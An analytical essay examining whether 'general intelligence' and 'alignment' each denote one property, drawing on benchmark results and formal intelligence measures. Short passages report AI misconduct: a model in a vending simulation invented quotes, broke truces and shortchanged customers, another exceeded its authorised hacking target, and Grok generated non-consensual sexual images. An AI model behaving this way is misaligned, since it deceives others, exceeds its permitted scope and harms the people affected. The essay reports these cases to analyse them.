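# Do "General Intelligence" and "Alignment" Each Name a Single Property?

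## What it would mean for these words to name one property

People use "general intelligence" and "alignment" to describe and compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Alignment is agreement between an AI system and some target, such as its user's intentions or human values. In ordinary use, both come in degrees. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a product announcement from September 2026, introduced the model of that name as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which presupposes that intelligence and alignment are each something a system can have more or less of. Critics of the two terms reply that each covers several properties, which can vary independently. The disputes are separate, since a finding about test scores may settle something about intelligence without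 settling anything about alignment.

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each round of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. Many current models also accept images. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples or on ratings of the model's answers. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, keep to a certain tone or refuse certain requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models to compare them.

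### Two puzzles

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 2,876 short questions about pictures, such as "how many eggs can these three trays hold?" The model answered only 27.5% of the counting questions correctly within three tries, and none of the other seven models did better. Each of these questions entered the benchmark only after three people had answered it correctly. An ordinary adult would solve almost none of the mathematics problems and nearly all of the counting questions. Is the adult or the model more intelligent?

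The contrast is real, but the design of the test enlarges it. Su and colleagues dropped questions that people found hard and then dropped questions that models found easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also kept only questions that some model had failed, yet the five best models still got 96% to 98% right on a single try. People who attempted the original version of each question got 90.8% right. These five models did worse when they had to be consistent across four variants of each question and four tries at each variant, getting an average of 85.8% of the question families right. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

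Scores also vary widely between visual tasks, so "good at mathematics, bad at seeing" is not quite the right description either. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% on questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie near another one. People got 71.3%, but they answered a different subset of the questions, so the comparison is rough. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) set tasks such as following a tangled rope to its end or finding every copy of a shape. Three people averaged 96.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. When the models could write and run their own image-processing code, Claude Fable 5 rose to 50.6% and GPT-5.5 to 37.6%, which reversed their order. Which of the two is better at visual tasks therefore depends on whether the code counts as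 part of the system.

Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social media platform X, illustrates the puzzle about alignment. In January 2026 people used it to create sexual images of others without their consent, according to The Record's *UK launches formal investigation into X over ‘nudification’ of children images*. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. In November two American attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that the capacity was deliberate, as the headline of Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) indicates. Grok did what its users asked and, if the allegation is correct, what its developers had designed it to do, but the people in the pictures were harmed. A model that refused would have been less aligned with its users and more aligned with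 the people in the pictures. It is hard to say which of the two models would be "more aligned" without specifying with whom.

Harm can also come from an incomplete instruction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing Claude Opus 5 as "the most aligned Opus model". Soon afterwards, the testing company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, instructing each to make more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, but also invented competitors' quotes to use against suppliers, broke 11 truces with rival models and paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so the instruction did not require Opus 5 to ignore its customers.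 Complaints to management had no effect in the simulation, and the models might behave differently in a live business.

### Four readings of "one property"

People who argue over whether intelligence or alignment is "one thing" often have different claims in mind. The most demanding claim is that the word names a *single cause*, one underlying feature that produces all the performances or behaviours the word covers. In sickle-cell disease, for example, one small change in the gene for part of haemoglobin causes anaemia, attacks of pain, damage to the spleen and frequent infections. If general intelligence were a single cause, one mechanism in a model would produce its proofs, translations and reading of pictures, and damage to that mechanism would impair them all. If alignment were a single cause, one internal feature would account for a model's honesty, its refusals and its respect for limits.

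A *single scale* requires less. We only need to be able to rank systems from less to more without arbitrary choices, whatever the causes. Temperature is a good example. When two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, so we can rank them without deciding what matters most about warmth. Temperature also has a known physical basis, which in a simple gas is the average energy of the molecules' random motion. But thermometers gave a sound ranking for well over a century before physicists worked that out.

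Much talk about AI assumes a scale of this sort. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe the usual picture, with narrow AI, which does a fixed range of tasks, at the bottom, artificial general intelligence (AGI) above it at about the human level, and superintelligence, which exceeds people in virtually every domain, at the top. They reject this axis, but point out that even a forecast of exponential growth in intelligence needs one.

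A single scale has trouble ranking two models when each is ahead on some tasks, because their order then depends on how the tasks are weighted. If one model scores at least as high as the other on every task, and higher on some, it ranks higher under any positive weights. In Su and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra got 82.5% on structured visual perception and 58.0% on reading text in images, while Qwen-3.8-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 73.1% and 62.7%. Let *w* be the weight on reading text and 1 − *w* the weight on visual perception. GPT-6 Astra's lead is then 9.4(1 − *w*) − 4.7*w*, which is positive when *w* is below two thirds and negative when it is above. Nothing about the two models determines what *w* should be, and a person who wants to digitise old letters has good reason to set it higher than a person who wants help with diagrams.

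The same check applies to alignment. OpenAI reported it as several separate scores, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on each test that listed both. On a trap built into a hacking exercise, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. On those tests alone, GPT-6 Astra is more aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol under any weighting. But OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, so if legible reasoning counts as part of alignment, the ranking depends on the weighting. The ranking of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the weighting. Opus 5 did better on OpenAI's test of safe computer use, scoring 11.5% against 22.0% (lower is better), but it treated Andon Labs' simulated customers far worse.

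A word can also be a *useful summary*, meaning that the things it covers correlate closely enough for one word or number to predict many of them. Socioeconomic status is an example. Researchers usually build it from income, education and occupation, and it predicts a good deal about people's health and their children's schooling. But it ranks some pairs of people only by convention. Whether a well-paid plumber ranks above a badly paid lecturer depends on the weights the researcher chooses, though few people think this ruins the measure.

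The opposing view is that the word covers a *family of properties* that are distinct but overlap or resemble each other. Something can have one of these properties without having another. The standard example is "game", which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous. Chess has rules and a winner, a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall may have neither, and solitaire has no opponent. People use the word without difficulty, but nobody would try to establish whether chess is more of a game than football.

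On the family view, the word covers several distinct properties that have no single cause. The word can still be a useful summary, because distinct properties may occur together most of the time, as high income and education do. People who accept both points can then disagree only about how often the properties occur separately, and whether they do so in the cases that matter.

Refuting a strong reading therefore does not refute the weaker ones. If one cause were present in different amounts and improved everything it touched, models would fall on a single scale, and one score would summarize their abilities very well. But one score could be a useful summary without a single scale, and a single scale could exist without one cause. Even if researchers proved that no one mechanism produces a model's abilities, those abilities might still rise together because developers give each new model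 more data, computing power and training of every kind. When two models each lead on some tasks, as GPT-6 Astra and Qwen-3.8-Max do, any complete ranking involves arbitrary choices, but an average might still predict most of their other scores. Su and colleagues' results bear on the scale but hardly at all on the summary, because a test that leaves out tasks that are easy for models cannot show how well one ability predicts another across ordinary tasks. It is at least as common to make the reverse mistake and treat a strong correlation as proof of one cause. A strong correlation supports a useful summary, but it could result from one cause, many causes or a shared history of training.

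### Where the terms came from

The term "general intelligence" began in psychology. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on each of the others. He proposed that a single quantity explained this pattern. Psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*. AI researchers later used similar words to distinguish systems that can handle many tasks from specialized ones such as chess programs. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that these researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological literature, even though developers score models on sets of benchmarks much as psychologists score people on sets of tests.

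"AI alignment" is a much younger term. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the earliest uses to 2014–2016, in writing about the risks and opportunities of highly advanced future systems, and find the full phrase "AI alignment" from around 2016. Academics and companies then applied it to systems already in use. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers described language models that were untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful as "not aligned with their users". In one common sense, then, aligning a model just means fine-tuning it until it behaves as its users or developers wish. This is very different from the original worry about machines that escape human control.

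### Reification

Reification is the mistake of treating a summary or an abstraction as if it were a thing with causes and effects of its own. A country's average household may contain 2.3 people. Builders can use that figure, but no household has 2.3 people, and the average does not cause anyone to have children.

For intelligence, the distinction that matters is Krakauer's between psychometric and psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity, the one dimension that captures most of what a set of test scores have in common. Psychological *g* is a supposed cause of that regularity, such as Spearman's "mental energy". A researcher can accept the regularity and deny the cause, as several theories of human intelligence do.

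It is easy to mistake a summary of an AI model's behaviour for an explanation of it. Someone averages a model's benchmark scores, calls the average its intelligence, and then explains a high score on the next benchmark by saying that the model is very intelligent. Unless the scores have a common cause, this only repeats that the model tends to score well. People can make the same mistake with "misalignment". They use the word for a list of unwanted behaviours, perhaps deception, sabotage and the evasion of oversight, and then say that a model deceived its user because it was misaligned. This helps explain the deception if the listed behaviours have a common cause, but otherwise it only classifies it.

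Still, a charge of reification also needs evidence. Someone in 1750 who insisted that temperature was only a number on a glass tube, with no physical quantity behind it, would have been wrong. Some summaries track a cause, and only investigation can show which ones do.

### Vague words and words with several meanings

A vague word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, like "light" in "a light suitcase", which can refer to weight or colour. A speaker can resolve vagueness, if necessary, by setting a cut-off, and ambiguity by saying which meaning is intended. Vagueness alone is not evidence against a single property, since "hot" is vague even though temperature is a single scale.

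Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" vague, but setting a cut-off would not solve the problem they describe, which is how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. They write that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but some equally plausible formula will always give a very different result. "General intelligence" is also ambiguous. In psychology, as Krakauer stresses, it refers to correlations between abilities, whereas in AI it usually refers to their breadth. Breadth is a property of an individual, but these correlations are measured across a population, so a hundred models whose scores rise and fall together would show a strong general factor even if none of them could do much.

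Ambiguity is the larger problem with alignment. Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts called alignment (roughly, doing tasks reliably, not worsening society and not seizing control). They also observe that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to say what is to be aligned, and with what. "Grok is aligned" is incomplete in the same way as "the house is to the left". When Grok made the images, it was aligned with its users but not with the people in the images. Specifying the target removes much of the puzzle about Grok, but less of the one about Opus 5. Even if the only target is what the owner of a vending-machine business would want, a model can be excellent at earning money and poor at honouring refunds, and it is still an open question whether those two belong to one property.

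## Arguments over the definition and measurement of general intelligence

General intelligence covers many tasks, so anyone measuring it in a system must decide which tasks count and how heavily to weigh each one. Most disputes over the definition are about this decision. Critics hold that no choice is the correct one. Some defenders have tried to derive the weights from mathematics, and others think people should choose a set of tasks and state it openly.

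### The case against a single line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual picture of intelligence the "linear model" and attribute it to well-known writers on AI such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom placed the best AI of the time far below a "human baseline" and described how a later system might reach that baseline, match all of humanity combined, and then keep improving. On this line, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below people even though it beats them at chess, because it can only play chess. The line therefore mixes how well a system performs with how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

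Chilson and Schwitzgebel first argue that the human level on a linear scale of intelligence is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess.

More recently, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has set two different standards for AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his earlier description of AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In February 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. The tester gives an AI only the science that people had before 1901, and the AI passes if it works out unaided what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Almost no human would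 pass this test. Hassabis could reply that the range of the human brain includes Einstein's, but then "human-level" covers everything from an ordinary adult to the best physicist of a century. In January 2026 Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported, and by October he expected AGI within two or three years. The meaning of that forecast depends on which test he had in mind.

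Critics call the human standard for general intelligence vague because it leaves open how to weight different abilities. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen-3.8-Max, for example, each outperformed the other on one visual task, so ranking them on the two tasks together depends on the weights. Critics also call the standard unprincipled because they see no reason for humans to set it. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so the standard could be based on apes instead. People learn languages easily, but they reason poorly about abstract propositions and have a very small working memory. A standard based on human abilities includes what people do well and omits much of what they do badly.

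Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that these problems would matter less if scientists could measure a real phenomenon of general intelligence that underlies performance in many domains, but they doubt that one exists. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they hold that people come prepared for a variety of specific intellectual operations. Human vision, for example, requires very complex processing, but it is not obviously part of the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition and of AI research, while including it requires deciding how much it counts. IQ tests do not solve this problem. Language models already score above the human average on them, but few people conclude from this alone that the models have human-level general intelligence. At best, performance on IQ test puzzles correlates with other abilities in humans,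 and that correlation need not hold for machines.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a similar point about animals in an essay that The New Atlantis quotes. He argued that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but that nobody has evidence of such a ranking.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Even a very simple system can achieve some goals in some environments, but no finite system can achieve every goal in every environment. A human, for example, would achieve very little in the deep sea or inside a star. General intelligence therefore varies by degree along a huge number of dimensions, and there is no definitive list of goals and environments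 from which to calculate a total.

One strange mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, just as people do when they fall for optical illusions. Similarly, an excellent score on one kind of test does not show broad abilities.

This is a good argument against a single scale, but it bears less on whether "general intelligence" is a useful summary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make part of their case conditional, writing that reducing intelligence to one line loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". How weak the correlations are has to be measured and cannot be determined by analyzing the concept.

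### The ranking that survives

Some comparisons are reliable even without agreed weights. Suppose three systems take a mathematics test and a vision test, each marked out of 100.

| System | Mathematics | Vision | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 64.5 | 70.5 |
| C | 95 | 80 | 90.5 | 84.5 |

If mathematics has a weight of 0.7 and vision 0.3, A beats B 75 to 64.5. If we reverse the weights, B wins 70.5 to 55. A leads only when the weight on mathematics exceeds 7/13, or about 0.54, and the scores provide no basis for choosing a weight of 0.6 over 0.5. But C beats both under any positive weights because it scores higher on each test.

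The result is a partial ranking in which C is above A and B, but A and B are not ranked against each other. This ranking is also less sensitive than the totals to how hard each test is. If the examiners replaced the mathematics test with a harder one, A might score 50 instead of 90, and the totals would change, but C would still be ahead of A as long as C did better on the new test.

If one system scores higher than another on every test, we can call it more generally intelligent without weighting the tests arbitrarily, but not every pair of systems can be ranked this way. How many pairs can be ranked depends on how strongly scores on different tests are correlated. If two systems are equally likely to win each of ten tests and the results are independent, the chance that one of them wins all ten is 1 in 512. If a system that wins one test usually wins the others, one system will win every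 test much more often. A partial ranking could therefore cover almost every pair of AI models or almost none.

### Weights from mathematics

The most ambitious attempt to avoid arbitrary weights came from two AI theorists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed it as a formula:

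Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ, such as a chess game or a maze, takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

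K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every additional bit. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives a weight of about one millionth. We multiply each reward by its weight and add up the results (Σ). The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

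Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. IQ tests already depend on this principle. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 writes 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and gives 58 next. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

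The measure ranks agents sensibly in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it only plays chess, which is one fairly complex environment out of infinitely many. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank, and wondered whether they might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for information from the human senses.

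Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), accept that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore rank very high while failing at most of the complicated things people care about.

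Some philosophers object to adding up the rewards at all. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that doing so assumes success in one environment is comparable with success in another. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. A "realist" about intelligence would say that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem of planning a path. A "pluralist" would reply that an observer has invented the shared problem. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism: if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel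 avoid this result because, on their definition, a creature that can achieve a wider range of goals is still more generally intelligent.

### The choice of reference machine

The more technical problem is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language. In this theory the language comes from a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the machine usually changes K only slightly, because a program written for one machine will run on another with a translator, so K changes by no more than the translator's length. If the object is a string of a trillion digits with no pattern, a few hundred extra bits hardly matter.

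In the Legg and Hutter formula, however, K is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. A much smaller difference is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose, for simplicity, that systems A and B face only two environments, the mathematics test and the vision test. On one machine the mathematics test has a description one bit shorter, which gives it twice the weight, and A wins by about 73 to 65. On another machine the vision test's description is shorter by one bit, and B wins by 70 to about 57.

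Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change which of two agents ranked as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be as bad as possible.

One of their proofs starts with a version of AIXI that scores highest on some reference machine. It then constructs an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. A different reference machine can give this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, the same version of AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one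 that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

A defender can reply that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be considered unnatural, but nobody has said exactly what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily other machines could simulate them, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines for which a short translator exists, but the translator has to run on some machine, and somebody still has to choose that machine. The formula makes progress by reducing an enormous number of arbitrary weights to one arbitrary choice, but it does not provide a single scale.

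Leike and Hutter's paper also shows that a partial ranking over all computable environments places no agent above another, because no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment repeats their shared history until they diverge, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. System C's lead over A would therefore disappear if we included an environment that rewards only A's wrong answers. No sensible examiner would include it, but even the safest comparison requires someone to decide which tasks to leave out.

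### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Critics of general intelligence often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in a 1997 paper. Roughly, the theorems prove that all methods of learning or search perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem given the same weight, so a method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

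For example, suppose a learner sees four binary digits, 0101, and has to predict the fifth. Of the 32 possible five-digit strings, two begin this way, 01010 and 01011. If all strings are equally likely, a learner that continues the pattern and one that breaks it are each right half the time. The same is true after any other four digits. Past experience doesn't help the learner, because under this assumption the first four digits give no information about the fifth.

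Past experience is useful in the actual world. Day follows night, objects keep their shapes, and a word that meant "bread" yesterday probably still does. A learner that expects such regularities will do better across a very wide range of real problems than one that doesn't. It will do terribly on problems where patterns always break, but it rarely meets any. The theorems show that no learner can succeed without assumptions about the world, but not that those assumptions must be so narrow that learning one task never helps with another.

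Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue that a definition covering "literally anything computable" is not feasible. They apply this argument to Legg and Hutter's definition, but the theorems require equal weights, and Legg and Hutter's are very unequal. Under those weights, one agent, AIXI, does score best, though it is infeasible because no computer can run it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. This is convincing if the tasks have nothing in common, but a person who learns arithmetic can use it in both accounting and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but note that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger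 depends on the tasks and the system. GPT-6 Astra can answer questions about photographs and carry out hacking exercises. This breadth did not prevent it from becoming excellent at research-level mathematics, though a specialist of the same size might have done even better.

### Must "general" mean "universal"?

In December 2025 LeCun and Hassabis argued in public about whether even people have general intelligence. LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people are bad at because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory, and in which computers have far surpassed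 them. He had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, but maintained that brains are "extremely general" because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that both the human brain and large AI models approximate Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. As for chess, Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

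Goldfeder and colleagues replied two months later. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but say it would not matter if it were. With finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and they feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

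Neither side's main argument is very good. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines would also count a very crude program as general. Given unlimited time and memory, a program that tries every possible rule, from shortest to longest, until one fits the data could learn any computable pattern. Few people would call it highly intelligent, because it would take longer than the age of the universe to learn anything interesting. When we call people general, we mean that they can learn many things in the time they have.

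The "tiny sliver" argument also applies to every finite system, however general. If a problem consists of ten yes-or-no facts and one yes-or-no answer, there are 1,024 possible combinations of facts. That makes 2^1024 possible rules for answering, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists that no one could have a reason to learn. A thermostat, a crow and a physicist can each represent only a minute fraction of them, as can any finite system, so that fraction can't be used to judge which of the three is more general.

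Using chess as the example confuses level of skill with range of skills. Carlsen's games show that the human ceiling in chess is low compared with a computer's, but not that people can learn only a few kinds of thing. Someone who plays chess badly, repairs pipes adequately and speaks passable Portuguese has a wide range, even if a specialized machine might easily beat them at each one.

Much of the dispute is about the word "general", which in ordinary English rarely means "universal". A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. The AI researcher François Chollet writes that human intelligence is "general" in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues see a contradiction in this, but something can be general and still have limits, as the store does. They anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about semantics, and answer that a field should name its final goal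 carefully, because a bad name may lead people to copy human abilities when other abilities would be more useful. That is a reasonable concern about research priorities, but it does not show that "general" is meaningless when it refers to breadth.

"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", proposed as a replacement for AGI, is the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. This definition covers at least as many tasks as most definitions of AGI. The proposal leaves open how to determine which tasks are useful, so the problem of choosing and weighing tasks remains.

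Hassabis is right, then, that general intelligence need not be universal. But a definition that does not require universality has to specify which tasks count and how wide a range of them is enough. A shopkeeper does not need an exact answer, because customers know roughly what a general store sells. People agree much less about what a generally intelligent machine should be able to do.

### Learning and doing

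Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by how wide a scope they require and by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. They list four scopes, ranging from "anything" to "anything humans can do that is important". The distinction between doing and learning divides general intelligence differently from a division by domain, such as mathematics or vision.

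In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, focuses on the difference between learning and doing. He writes that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. A child may have few skills but acquire new ones quickly, while an adult with anterograde amnesia, who can no longer form new memories, may keep great expertise but learn nothing. In healthy people learning and doing go together, so one word covers both. In AI they are usually separate, because developers train a model, test it and then put it to use.

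Current language models do not fit the division perfectly. A model can often pick up an invented notation from a few examples in its instructions and use it correctly, without any change to its adjustable numbers. This resembles learning, but the model has to start again once the instructions are gone. Drexler's basic point still holds. Two models might be equally good at a hundred tasks today, while one needs a thousand examples to learn the next task and the other needs ten. Whether they are equally intelligent depends on whether we mean how well they do current tasks or how efficiently they learn new ones.

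Chollet goes further and equates intelligence with learning. In a 2019 paper that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knows before it begins, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is roughly how much the test tasks differ from the practice tasks. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after ten million games and the other after a hundred. By Chollet's definition, the second is much more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in a library of good openings. On this view, skill is a product of intelligence but a poor measure of it, since a developer can increase skill by adding data.

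Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the same distinction against the linear model. They compare it to psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (the capacity to reason flexibly about new problems). Their definition covers both, and they see no principled way to weigh one against the other. A system with more skill and a system that learns faster are then in the same position as A and B.

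Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on learning at least have a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. Speed is easy to measure on any one task, but one system may learn languages quickly and card games slowly while another does the reverse. Putting them on a single scale requires combining these speeds, as Chollet's definition does "over a scope of tasks". Distinguishing learning from doing usefully exposes an ambiguity, but it leaves two quantities that need weights where there was previously one.

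### Choosing the tasks openly

Another response is to accept that every measure of generality depends on a set of tasks and make this part of the definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) does this formally by replacing "system A is an AGI" with AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). T is a family of tasks, μ is a distribution over how often each task comes up, and Π is the measure of performance. B is a budget that limits computing power, memory, data, time and tool use. The generality of A is its average performance on tasks drawn from μ within the budget. Majumdar considers a claim that a system is an AGI undefined, and therefore neither true nor false, unless it specifies all four.

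He argues that the two common ways to avoid specifying them fail. "Human-level" does not specify the tasks, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if it covers every problem, because no algorithm can solve certain problems, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. If it covers only some problems, the definition depends entirely on which ones are included.

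A distribution of tasks also gives a reason to choose particular weights. If 70% of the questions a company receives are about mathematics and 30% are about pictures, it can weight the two scores by 0.7 and 0.3. System A then scores 75 and system B scores 64.5, so A is better for this company. A company with the opposite mixture should prefer B. Both rankings are objective, but each depends on the tasks as well as the systems, so neither shows that A or B has more general intelligence in itself.

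Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can cause a system to stop qualifying as an AGI. Any pass mark has this effect. If a system must succeed on 90% of tasks and succeeds on exactly 90%, making the tasks it fails even slightly more common will disqualify it. Average performance is much more stable. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01. The result is a good reason to distrust a sharp boundary between AGI and everything else, but it does little to undermine comparisons by degree.

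In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They think tests of AI intelligence usually assume that a system should do well across many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent the abilities that matter, and that success comes from an underlying trait called intelligence. They keep only the first assumption. For example, an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo, and measure how well it plays all three, without assuming that it has an underlying "athletic intelligence".

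Measuring how widely a system succeeds is a sound way to avoid reifying general intelligence, because it does not assume that success has a single cause. But it still requires a choice about how to weight the tasks. Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, nearly the same definition as Majumdar's. They ask researchers to test models on a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but this leaves open what the sample should represent.

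Dhar and colleagues also arrange tasks by difficulty. Two models may both succeed on 80% of tasks, while one fails only on the hardest and the other fails on some that are trivial. The average doesn't show this difference, so the researchers plot each model's success against difficulty and calculate S, the spread of its successes along that axis. Their measure of generality is 1/S. It is high when a model solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it, and low when its successes are scattered.

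This measure captures something the average misses, but it is not enough by itself. Under the formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has a generality of about 0.4, even though it can do everything the first model can and more. Interpreting the score also requires knowing how difficult a task the model can solve, so at least two numbers are needed.

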